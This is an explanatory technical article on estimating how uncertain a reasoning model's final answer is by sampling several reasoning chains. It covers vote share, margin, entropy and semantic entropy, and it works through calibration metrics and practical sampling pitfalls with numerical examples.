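# Estimating how uncertain a reasoning model's answer is by sampling several reasoning chains

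## What answer-level uncertainty is and how an estimate of it is scored

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws one of them. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate text, such as trial calculations, checks and abandoned attempts, before it answers. Chains can be very long, and Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 60,000 tokens per run in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*.

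Because the program draws tokens at random, the same question can produce a different chain on the next run, and sometimes a different answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. The program divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. At temperature 1, the draws follow the model's own probabilities. Below 1, the program picks the most likely tokens more often, and near 0 it picks the single most likely token almost every time. Del and colleagues used the temperature that each model's developers recommend, which was 1.0 for one of their three models and 0.6 for the other two.

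Answer-level uncertainty is how unsure one should be that the final answer is correct. It differs from uncertainty about the next word. A model may give "so" and "therefore" similar probabilities when the choice doesn't affect the answer, and it may put nearly all its probability on the last digit of a wrong answer. A system with a good estimate of answer-level uncertainty could use it to decide when to decline to answer, pass the question to a person, or run the model more times.

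### The sum over chains

Write x for the question, r for a chain and a for an answer. The probability that a fresh run ends in answer a is

p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(a | x, r)

Here p(r | x) is the probability that the model writes chain r, and p(a | x, r) is the probability that it gives answer a after writing that chain. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) describe reasoning models this way in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, treating the chain as a hidden variable. In their view, the relevant quantity is the total probability of an answer across all the chains the model could have written.

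Computing this sum directly is infeasible because there are too many possible chains, but repeated runs can estimate it. Each run draws a chain according to its probability, so the fraction of K runs that end in answer a is an unbiased estimate of p(a | x). The estimate applies only to the model, prompt and sampling settings used. Changing the temperature, for example, changes the distribution.

A single run gives only one term of the sum. Suppose a model has only two ways of solving a problem. With probability 0.6 it writes a chain after which it answers 12 with probability 0.99 and 15 with probability 0.01. With probability 0.4 it writes a chain after which it answers 12 with probability 0.01 and 15 with probability 0.99. Summing over both chains gives p(12) = 0.598 and p(15) = 0.402, so the model is fairly evenly split between the two answers. Yet someone who observes one run, even with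 access to every token probability, will almost always see an answer that had probability 0.99 after that chain.

Entropy puts a number on this. The entropy of a distribution, H = −Σ p log p, is zero when one answer has all the probability and, with logarithms to base 2, equals one bit when two answers are equally likely. The entropy of the answer splits into two parts:

H(A | x) = average over chains of H(A | x, r) + I(A; R | x)

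The average, weighted by p(r | x), is the uncertainty that remains once a chain is finished. The term I(A; R | x), the mutual information between answer and chain, measures disagreement between chains as the amount one would learn about the answer from knowing which chain the model wrote. Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, rearranges the same identity to give the drop in entropy that a chain brings about. In the example above, the total is 0.972 bits, of which 0.081 are within chains and 0.891 between them.

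The between-chain part can't be measured from a single chain, because it reflects disagreement between chains. Entropy computed by counting answers is always exactly zero for one run. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) uses 16 sampled continuations for such a count and notes that the estimate is biased for any finite number of samples. The bias is downward because a small sample tends to miss rare answers. The between-chain part also can't be negative, because conditioning on a chain cannot raise entropy on average, as *DualSpec* (2026) points out in a study of research agents. A method that measures only the within-chain part will therefore tend to understate the total.

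How much it understates uncertainty depends on how much remains at the end of a real chain, and most of the evidence suggests that little does. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) reports an experiment that cut chains off at several points up to 75% of their length, appended a sentence asking for the final answer, and sampled eight continuations from each cut. Answer entropy fell along the chain in much the same way across models and difficulty levels, and it ended low whether the final answer was right or wrong. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) propose, from their work on models that read images, that the chain settles on a conclusion before the model formally states it, so the probability of the answer's tokens increasingly measures consistency with the chain. In one of their examples, the correct answer is 2 inches, but the model's confidence rises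 as its chain converges on 3. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a workaround for the same saturation, which was to cut a Gemini model's chain at 90% of its length and read the answer probabilities there.

Guo fed the reference answer into a separate model and measured that model's entropy over the answer's tokens. The entropy fell steadily along correct chains and often stayed flat or rose along incorrect ones. This looks like a counterexample, but the method does not measure how uncertain the original model was about its own answer. It also needs the reference answer, so it cannot estimate uncertainty on a new question.

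The split shows where the variation in a model's output arises, but not why. Machine learning researchers use the same arithmetic to separate noise in the data from a model's ignorance, but the between-chain part doesn't necessarily measure ignorance. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) computes an equivalent quantity for rankings that a model produces over repeated trials (the entropy of the average ranking minus the average of the entropies) and does not claim that it identifies noise or ignorance.

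### Repeating an answer and being right

Running a model a million times would let us estimate p(a | x) almost exactly, and so tell how likely another chain is to repeat the answer. But this is not the probability that the answer is correct, because the formula doesn't include the correct answer. A model that has learned a false fact may reach the same wrong answer in every chain (a wrong consensus), and its answer entropy will then be zero.

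The two probabilities match under some conditions. In more than 650 experiments, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 responses per question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of the largest group with how often that group's answer was correct. The match was close for base models, which have had only the initial training to predict text, as long as they answered in a phrase or a sentence. When the largest group held 70% of the samples, its answer was right about 70% of the time.

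Their explanation is based on the training loss. If a model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from them would lower the loss, and pretraining should make such an easy improvement. But the model can only make that adjustment if it can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed.

There is little reason to expect either condition to hold for reasoning models. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers without penalizing misjudged probabilities, and a model working through a hard problem usually cannot predict its final answer. Nakkiran and colleagues predicted that both reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning could disrupt calibration, and in mathematics they found poor calibration whenever models reasoned before answering. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the most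 common answer from base models that reasoned step by step was almost always correct but held only a weak plurality, so its share of the samples understated its reliability. But models trained further after the base stage were overconfident on a harder set of competition-style problems.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that switching on the reasoning mode, with the weights held fixed, made two independent wrong answers to the same problem more likely to coincide in all ten comparisons. A vote share of 0.6 therefore doesn't always correspond to the same chance of being correct. Like every other signal, it needs to be checked on questions with known answers, for the model and kind of question at hand.

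### Ranking and calibration

Scoring an estimator requires a set of questions with known answers. In *TrAC* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a checker compares each final answer with a reference and records 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, while the estimator must produce its score without seeing the reference or the label. The evaluator must also decide which answer to score. Del and colleagues score the plurality answer, the one that more chains reach than any other. Yu and colleagues score one particular response, and they also count the share of chains that agree with it. These two shares can differ. If five chains out of eight say 12 and the user saw the run that said 15, the plurality's vote share of 0.625 measures agreement with 12 rather than with the answer the user saw.

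AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A confidence score is calibrated if answers given confidence p are correct a fraction p of the time. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, give the example that about 80% of answers with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. The Brier score is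 the mean of (confidence − label)², so lower is better, and it depends on both ranking and calibration.

Take six answers, three of them correct, and ten equal bins with 0.90 falling in the top one:

| Answer | Correct? | Signal A | Signal B | Signal A, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | yes | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | no | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | yes | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
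| 5 | no | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 6 | no | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| **ECE** | | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Signal A ranks well. Of the nine possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer it orders eight properly, and only answer 3 sits above a correct one. But its mean confidence is 0.95 and half the answers are wrong, so as a probability it is badly off. Signal B gives every answer 0.50. It is perfectly calibrated and useless for telling good answers from bad, and its Brier score still beats signal A's. The last column replaces every score of signal A above 0.95 with 0.75 and the rest with 0. That removes the calibration error at a small cost in ranking, since it creates ties. (The example cheats by choosing the new values on the same six answers. In practice one fits them on separate data.)

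Given labelled examples, rescaling the scores can usually fix poor calibration, but it can't fix a poor ranking if it preserves their order. This is largely why researchers in this area use AUROC as their main measure. Del and colleagues give two further reasons: models' written confidence figures are often on the wrong scale, and vote share is coarse, since with two chains it can only be 0.5 or 1. Calibration still matters when someone will read the score as a probability, or use it to set a threshold and expect a particular error rate.

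AUROC can also mislead. Althoubi warns that reading a signal in the wrong direction turns an AUROC of 0.72 into 0.28. The right direction is not always obvious. At identical weights, Althoubi found that a higher answer probability predicted correctness with reasoning off and error with reasoning on. AUROC is also unstable on small test sets. For confidence stated after a single run, Del and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.787 on 1,351 mathematics questions, with a bootstrap standard deviation of 0.010. On 60 competition problems, the AUROC was 0.664 with a standard deviation of 0.076, which is too large to support much of a conclusion. Finally, AUROC averages over every possible threshold, whereas a working system uses one, which determines its coverage (the share of questions it answers) and its selective risk (its error rate on those questions).

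### What each method needs

Methods differ in how much access to the model they require. Some need only its text output and work by counting matching answers, grouping answers by meaning, or asking the model how sure it is. Others need the probabilities of the tokens the model generated. Probes are small classifiers that learn to predict correctness from a model's internal activations (the hidden states), so in practice they require a model whose weights are available.

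Commercial APIs often return only text, and the text may be incomplete. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reports that requests for token probabilities on several GPT-5 models returned the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models," though the same user still obtained some from GPT-5.1. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking* documentation, its interface returns a summary of the reasoning chain, so final answers can still be counted, but methods that need the chain's exact wording can't be used. Callers may also be unable to change the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that the model silently ignores temperature settings, so a caller may not notice that changing them has no effect on the spread of the answers.

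A method that uses only one chain cannot measure disagreement between chains, but it may still predict errors. Del and colleagues suggest that a model can consider and reject several candidate answers within one long chain, so a single run can reveal some of the uncertainty that would otherwise take several runs to detect. On their science and engineering tasks, confidence stated after one run had an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.666 for vote share from two chains and 0.755 for vote share from eight.

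| Method | What it reads | Access | Chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | Fraction of chains that reach the plurality answer | Text | Several |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of the answers after grouping by meaning | Text, plus a way to judge sameness of meaning | Several |
| Stated confidence | A number the model writes when asked how sure it is | Text | One or more |
| Answer-token probability | Probability of the answer's tokens, given the chain | Token probabilities | One |
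| Trace confidence | Token probabilities averaged along the chain | Token probabilities | One |
| Probe | Internal activations, through a small classifier | Hidden states, plus answers labelled right or wrong | One |

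## Sampling the chains and counting their answers

Vote share grew out of self-consistency, a method for improving accuracy that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) presented in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The method relies on the idea that a hard problem usually has several valid routes to its one correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. The usual practice was to generate a single chain by taking the most likely token at every step. They instead sampled 40 chains and returned the most common answer. One of their examples asks for the distance between a cyclist's two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The chain built from the most likely tokens subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40, while two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. On GSM8K,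 self-consistency raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

These models wrote short chains because the prompt contained worked examples; they were not reasoning models. The procedure is the same for a reasoning model, but each chain takes far more compute.

Each chain's answer counts as one vote. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the chain's length-adjusted probability and got 74.1% accuracy, no better than unweighted voting, because the model gave nearly equal probabilities to all its chains. Althoubi later tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, and weighted voting was not significantly better than unweighted voting in any of them.

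Using the vote as a confidence score began as a side observation in the same paper. On GSM8K, the share of chains that agreed with the final answer correlated strongly with accuracy, so Wang and colleagues suggested using agreement as an "uncertainty estimate". In *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024) then tested agreement as a confidence score on nine reasoning datasets. It almost always had a better Brier score than token probabilities or the model's stated confidence. Ding (2026) reports in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that systems now use agreement to route questions between cheap and expensive models, decide how many samples to draw, and decide when to abstain.

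These uses require more from the vote than Wang and colleagues' original one, which was to pick the right answer. That only requires the right answer to be more likely than any single wrong one. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) expresses this as a margin, the probability that a chain reaches the correct answer minus the probability that it reaches the most common wrong answer. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the margin is 0.3. One chain is then right 65% of the time, and the majority of nine chains is right 83% of the time. If the margin is −0.3, the figures are 35% and 17%. Sampling more chains reduces random error, but it also makes a systematic error more likely to win the vote. A confidence score has to distinguish these two cases, and the votes alone don't show whether the margin is positive or negative.

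### The procedure

1. Fix the prompt. Every chain gets the same question and instructions, including a set form for the answer, such as a box or the words "The answer is".
2. Choose the temperature and the token limit.
3. Draw K chains independently, each in a fresh context. Asking for ten answers in one conversation won't do, because the later answers can copy the earlier ones. A fixed random seed or a cached reply can also spoil the sample by returning the same chain ten times.
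4. Extract the final answer from each chain. Arzhantsev and colleagues split the output at the marker that ends the reasoning and treat only what follows as the answer. This keeps a value that the model tried and dropped along the way out of the count.
5. Normalize the answers, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same number, "3 m" and "300 cm" as the same length, and "(B)" and "Option B" as the same choice.
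6. Count them. Report the plurality answer and its vote share, together with K and the number of chains that gave no usable answer.

Wang and colleagues recommend starting with K = 5 or 10 chains, which brought most of the gain in accuracy. With GPT-3.5-turbo, Lyu and colleagues found that the Brier score improved clearly with as few as three to five samples and little more after 15 to 20. Both results come from models with short chains. In reasoning models, too, vote share ranks right answers above wrong ones more reliably as K grows.

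### Ten chains worked through

Suppose the question is a competition problem with a whole-number answer, and K is 10. Six chains end in 204, two end in 212, one ends in 198, and one hits the token limit before reaching an answer.

The plurality answer is 204. Its vote share is 6/9, or 0.67, if we drop the unfinished chain, and 6/10 if we count that chain as a vote for nothing. The margin over the runner-up is (6 − 2)/9, or 0.44. The entropy over the nine answers, with natural logarithms, is

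H = −(6/9) ln(6/9) − (2/9) ln(2/9) − (1/9) ln(1/9) ≈ 0.85 nats

Nine answers are a small sample, and an interval shows how small. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for proportions because it behaves well with few observations. For an observed share p̂ among n answers it runs between

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p̂ = 6/9 and n = 9 this gives about 0.35 to 0.88. The same share from 90 answers would give 0.56 to 0.76.

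This interval describes what a new chain would answer if it finished, not whether 204 is correct. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes agreement as "not a correctness probability".

Even as a statement about the model, the interval is slightly too favorable to 204. The formula assumes that we chose the answer before counting the votes, but we picked 204 because it had the most. Choosing an answer this way tends to overstate its share. With one chain, for example, the share is always 1. Ten chains also can't settle which answer the model favors. Eight of them split 6–2 between 204 and 212, and eight tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 29% of the time.

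### Temperature and sampling settings

Lowering the temperature makes the chains agree more often without making the model more accurate. Suppose the answer depends on a single early token, and at temperature 1 the model gives probability 0.6 to the token that leads to 204 and 0.4 to the one that leads to 212. The probability of 204 rises to 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and to 0.88 at 0.2. Near zero, almost every chain ends in 204, so a vote share of 1 shows only that the sampling was close to deterministic.

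*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of temperature on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a reasoning model trained to forecast news events. The study ran the model ten times on each of 296 questions at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. As the temperature rose, the average vote share fell steadily from 66% to 30%. The accuracy of individual runs stayed at about 37% up to a temperature of roughly 1.6, then dropped.

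A vote share of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing the sampling temperature, and a threshold chosen at one temperature can't be reused at another. At very high temperatures, some of the disagreement arises because the sampling itself disrupts the reasoning in some chains. The temperature sweep does not identify a best temperature for confidence estimation, because average agreement doesn't show how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones.

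Researchers have chosen quite different sampling temperatures. Wang and colleagues used 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model, and Lyu and colleagues used 0.4. *CaliDist* (2026) reports a self-consistency baseline that draws 15 responses at temperature 1.5 to make them diverse.

Researchers usually start with the developer's recommended temperature for a reasoning model, which normally comes with a value for top-p. Top-p restricts each draw to the smallest set of most-likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p, removing the unlikely tail. Del and colleagues tested three models. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the recommended value of both settings is 1.0. The developers of the other two models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, recommend a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which sharpens the distribution. Althoubi tested eight models, all with temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95.

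Vote shares from gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 at these settings therefore can't be compared directly, even if the two models were equally able. The recommended values are still worth keeping because the model will normally run at them in use, so the votes reflect the system that people get. If a hosted model ignores the caller's temperature, the caller can still count votes, but should recheck the scores whenever the provider changes the model or its settings.

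### Lost, split and tied votes

Token limits matter more for reasoning models than they did for the short chains of 2022. A limit that is too low cuts off the longest chains, which tend to come from the questions the model finds hardest. If five of ten chains run out of tokens and the other five agree, the vote share is 1.0 among the finished chains but 0.5 among all ten. The first figure leaves out the unfinished chains, which are the clearest sign of trouble.

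Del and colleagues discard runs that don't follow the required format, and fewer than 1% of their questions end up with no valid run. Discarding is reasonable when failures are rare. When they are common, a larger token limit is better, and if the budget doesn't allow one, counting unfinished chains in the denominator is more cautious. The same rule has to apply to the calibration questions and to those in live use. Althoubi, who allowed 32,768 tokens per run, recommends reporting the share of runs that produced an answer, and giving the truncation rate separately for each dataset because a pooled figure hides the datasets where many runs reach the limit.

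Extraction errors can raise or lower the vote share. Wang and colleagues' parser for arithmetic took the first number after the words "The answer is". This works when the model keeps to the format, but it could read "3/4" as 3 and add a vote to the wrong answer. A parser that returns a default value such as 0 or "A" when it fails is worse, because all its failures count as votes for the same answer.

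The opposite error is to count equivalent answers as different. If the program compares answers as raw text, three chains that write 0.5 and three that write 1/2 look like an even split. For mathematics, Arzhantsev and colleagues take the boxed expression and check it with Math-Verify, which compares formulas symbolically. Invalid responses can also inflate the number of distinct answers. On a test with four options, one of Althoubi's models appeared to give 20 different answers, but only four remained once Althoubi removed the responses that matched none of the options. The responses the grader couldn't match also tended to be longer than the rest, so here too the losses were not random. For answers with no standard form, such as explanations or programs, normalization isn't enough, and one has to group them by meaning.

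Ties are mostly a problem when few chains are sampled. With two chains, every disagreement is a tie. With nine chains on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the correct answer tied for the lead on 1.0% of problems for GPT-4.1 mini and 2.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, according to *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*. Del and colleagues break ties at random. Breaking them alphabetically would favor option A in multiple choice. Ties are also worth recording, because a tie means the returned answer did no better than another one.

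On multiple-choice questions, chains may also agree simply because the model favors whichever option is in a certain position. Ding shuffled the options and found that this bias caused part of the agreement. One precaution is to shuffle the options separately for each chain and convert each chosen letter back to its option text before counting. The votes then estimate the model's answer averaged over orderings, which differs slightly from its answer to the prompt as written.

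The number of options also sets a floor under the vote share. Ding puts this floor near 1/4 for four options, but it is higher for small K. If eight chains guess blindly among four options, the winner's vote share averages 0.44, and at least half the chains agree 45% of the time. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 nano's vote share averaged 0.76 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, but its plurality answer was right only 40% of the time. On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, its vote share averaged 0.39 and its plurality answer was right 23% of the time. The average vote share overstated accuracy by 36 points on GPQA Diamond and 16 on AIME, so a threshold set on one kind of question will not suit the other.

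### Vote share, margin and entropy compared

Once the counts are in, there are several ways to turn them into a score. Vote share looks only at the winner, the margin over the runner-up looks at the top two answers, and entropy takes in the whole distribution. Lyu and colleagues compared all three. To get an entropy score that rises with confidence, they divided the entropy by its maximum for the number of distinct answers observed and subtracted the result from 1. (When all the chains agree this would mean dividing zero by zero, so one sets the score to 1.)

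With up to three chains the choice makes no difference to the ranking of questions, since the three scores put every possible pattern of votes in the same order. The same is true for any K when only two answers are possible. They start to disagree at four chains, and the reason is easiest to see when the winner's share is fixed. Here are three ways in which the leading answer can get six votes out of nine:

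| Votes | Vote share | Margin | Entropy (nats) | 1 − normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| 6, 2, 1 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

Vote share can't distinguish these cases. The last row looks most certain by the margin, because the opposing votes are scattered, while the first looks most certain by raw entropy, because there are only two candidates. Normalizing the entropy reverses its order here, so two programs that both report "entropy over answers" may differ in which question they rank as more doubtful. The margin is the more natural measure when the main danger is a strong rival answer. Entropy suits cases where many different answers with few votes each suggest that the model has no settled method.

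Lyu and colleagues found that no measure was best for every model. With 40 samples per question, vote share had the best Brier score for LLaMA-70B at 0.154, followed by the margin at 0.165 and normalized entropy at 0.182. For GPT-4, the margin was best at 0.114, followed by entropy at 0.116 and vote share at 0.119. They recommend the margin as a default because it was usually best or close to it. They suspect the difference between models comes from training on human feedback, which GPT-4 had received and LLaMA had not, but they had no matched pair of models to test this.

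Part of this may have a simpler explanation. The margin can never be larger than the vote share, so switching to it lowers the stated confidence. That improves the Brier score of an overconfident model and can worsen that of a model whose vote share was about right. The gap may therefore reflect the scales of the scores, and rescaling them on labelled examples could remove much of it. Lyu and colleagues also ran a test that depends less on scale, in which they tuned a threshold for each score and checked how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. Entropy and the margin did equally well on GSM8K, while vote share and entropy did best on a set of questions about family relationships.

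All of these models predate reasoning models. Althoubi's more recent results cover eight models, four of them reasoning models, with eight chains per question. Entropy over the sampled answers had an average AUROC between 0.828 and 0.879, depending on the model. Entropy over the tokens of a single answer, which often goes by the same name, was far less stable, with an AUROC that ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 across benchmarks for one model. Althoubi also describes plain agreement as the strongest of the six signals used in a combined score.

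Vote share is the sensible default because it is the easiest score to explain and there is no strong evidence that the alternatives rank answers better. The full counts take almost no space to store, and keeping them makes it possible to compute the other scores later and compare them on labelled questions.

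## Grouping free-form answers by meaning with semantic entropy

Counting votes only works if a program can tell when two answers are the same. It can match numbers and option letters after some normalization, but a model rarely words an explanation the same way twice. Asked why ice floats, a model may write "Ice is less dense than liquid water" in one run and "Because water is denser than ice" in the next. A program that compares text counts these as two answers, so a question the model answers consistently looks as uncertain as one where it guesses.

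Code is also hard to group by its text, because two programs can differ in every line and still return the same output for every input, while changing "<" to "<=" can break a program. Proofs are even harder to group. Two runs almost never produce the same text, yet every attempt ends in the statement the question asked for. Matching the text therefore puts each proof in its own group, and matching the conclusions puts them all together, including the invalid ones. Neither grouping shows whether the steps are valid, so a proof checker or a grader has to check them.

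For answers written as sentences, *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed semantic entropy, the entropy over groups of sampled answers that share a meaning.

### From sampled answers to clusters

1. Draw K answers to the question, as for a vote.
2. Attach the question to each answer. "Paris" alone makes no claim, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it does.
3. Test pairs of answers for entailment in both directions. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The usual tool is a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small classifier that labels a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. A general-purpose language model with a suitable prompt can do the same job.
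4. Put two answers in the same cluster only if each entails the other. "She was born in Paris" entails "She was born in France", but the reverse fails, so these two stay apart.
5. Compute the entropy over the clusters.

Suppose eight runs on the question about ice give eight differently worded answers:

| Meaning | Answers | Count | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower density | "Ice is less dense than liquid water." "Because water is denser than ice." "Its density is lower than water's." "Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense." "Freezing makes water expand, which lowers its density." | 5 | 0.625 | 0.29 |
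| Trapped air | "Air bubbles in the ice hold it up." "Ice contains pockets of air that make it buoyant." | 2 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Surface tension | "Surface tension keeps it on top." | 1 | 0.125 | 0.26 |

All eight strings differ, so the entropy over strings is ln 8 = 2.08 nats, the maximum for eight answers. The entropy over meanings is 0.90 nats.

The entropy depends on how the answers are grouped. Two answers in the first row add that water expands on freezing. They entail the three shorter ones but not vice versa, so a strict test could split the five into groups of 3 and 2. This would raise the entropy to 1.32 nats with no change in the model's behavior. Merging the first two rows by mistake would lower the entropy to 0.38 nats.

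Eight answers form 28 pairs. Kuhn and colleagues avoid comparing most of them by checking each new answer against only one member of each existing cluster, which can reduce the number of comparisons to nine here. The shortcut assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. A classifier's outputs don't always satisfy this assumption, so the clusters can depend on the order in which the answers are processed.

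### Weighting by probability or counting

The original definition uses the probabilities that the model gives to its answers. The probability of an answer s is the product of its token probabilities, and the probability of a meaning c is the sum over all the ways of expressing it:

P(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over every s that means c

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x), summed over meanings

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats over strings and 0.33 over meanings.

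Nobody can list every possible answer, so in practice the sums run over the sampled ones. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the usual form in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. They add up the probabilities in each cluster and divide by the total over all clusters, so that the shares sum to 1. (The 2023 paper instead averaged −log P(c | x) over the clusters, which gives a rare meaning as much weight as a common one.) They also propose a discrete version that needs no token probabilities. If nᵢ of the K answers fall in cluster i, then

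SE(x) ≈ −Σ (nᵢ/K) log(nᵢ/K)

The ice example used this version. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well on sentence-length answers.

With a reasoning model, only the counting version remains practical. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 writes chains of 12,000 to 23,000 tokens. If the tokens of a 12,000-token chain have a geometric mean probability of 0.9, the whole chain has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁴⁹, which is too small for ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Using logarithms avoids the underflow but leaves a worse problem. At the same mean, a chain 100 tokens shorter is about 38,000 times as probable. If nine chains agreed on one answer and a slightly shorter tenth chain gave a different one, the tenth chain's answer would get nearly all the weight, and the entropy would be close to zero.

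Farquhar and colleagues reduce the effect of length by replacing the product of token probabilities with their geometric mean. They note that this has little theoretical justification, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) calls it a heuristic. For long chains, the geometric means tend to be similar, so weighting by them gives nearly the same result as plain counting. Wang, Wei and colleagues found the same when they weighted votes by length-adjusted probability. Counting needs no length adjustment because likely chains already appear more often in the sample.

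A sounder way to use probabilities is to read only the final answer's probability after each chain and average over chains. With that probability usually close to 1, this too gives almost the same result as counting. (Ciosek and colleagues also have a Bayesian estimator that needs fewer samples.)

The entailment test should compare only the final answers. In the cycling problem from the previous section, two chains reached 25 by different calculations. Their texts don't entail each other, so clustering whole chains would put them in separate groups even though their answers agree. A correct chain and a wrong one may also share every step but the last, so clustering could group them together. NLI models are trained on pairs of sentences, and thousands of tokens of trial and error are very different from their training data. If the final answer is long, one can ask the model to end with a one-sentence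 conclusion and compare the conclusions.

### When the answers are short

When answers have a standard form, two of them mean the same thing exactly when they match after normalization, so using an entailment model to group them could only add errors. The clusters are then the vote groups, nᵢ/K is the fraction of votes for answer i, and discrete semantic entropy equals the entropy of the vote. For the nine finished chains from the previous section, with votes of 6, 2 and 1, both entropies are 0.85 nats.

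Some recent papers use the name "semantic entropy" for this simpler quantity. He, Liu and Sanchez (2026), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision*, extract the final answer from each chain, group equal answers and divide the entropy by log K, where K is the number of chains. Votes of 6, 2 and 1 give a normalized entropy of 0.39, or a confidence score of 0.61. The normalization that Lyu and colleagues used gives a confidence score of 0.23 for the same votes. Dividing by log K preserves the ranking by raw entropy as long as K is fixed, whereas their normalization can change it.

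*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) shows how much the benefit of grouping depends on the answers. With Gemma-7B on SVAMP, a set of elementary arithmetic word problems, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.841 in the weighted version and 0.845 in the counting version, compared with 0.835 for predictive entropy, which doesn't group by meaning. On biomedical questions from BioASQ, grouping raised the AUROC from 0.678 to about 0.84.

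### The original experiments and their scope

Kuhn and colleagues tested models from the OPT family with up to 30 billion parameters, sampling ten answers per question. They used about 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, which the model answered from memory, and about 8,000 from CoQA, which come with a passage of text. For the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, while counting the distinct meanings gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the sampled answers had 3.89 distinct meanings on average when the model got the question wrong and 1.89 when it got the question right. The researchers labelled 300 generations by hand to check the entailment test, which was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Their test of correctness was looser and accepted any answer with a word-overlap score above 0.3 against the reference.

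Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on 400 questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, web searches and arithmetic. They sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1 and used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment. Over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping, 0.687 for a classifier on the model's hidden states, and 0.698 for the probability the model gave to its answer being true.

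The scored answer came from an eleventh run, at temperature 0.1. Semantic entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so its value is the same whether that answer falls in the largest cluster or in a cluster of its own. A system that shows users one answer should also record which cluster that answer belongs to.

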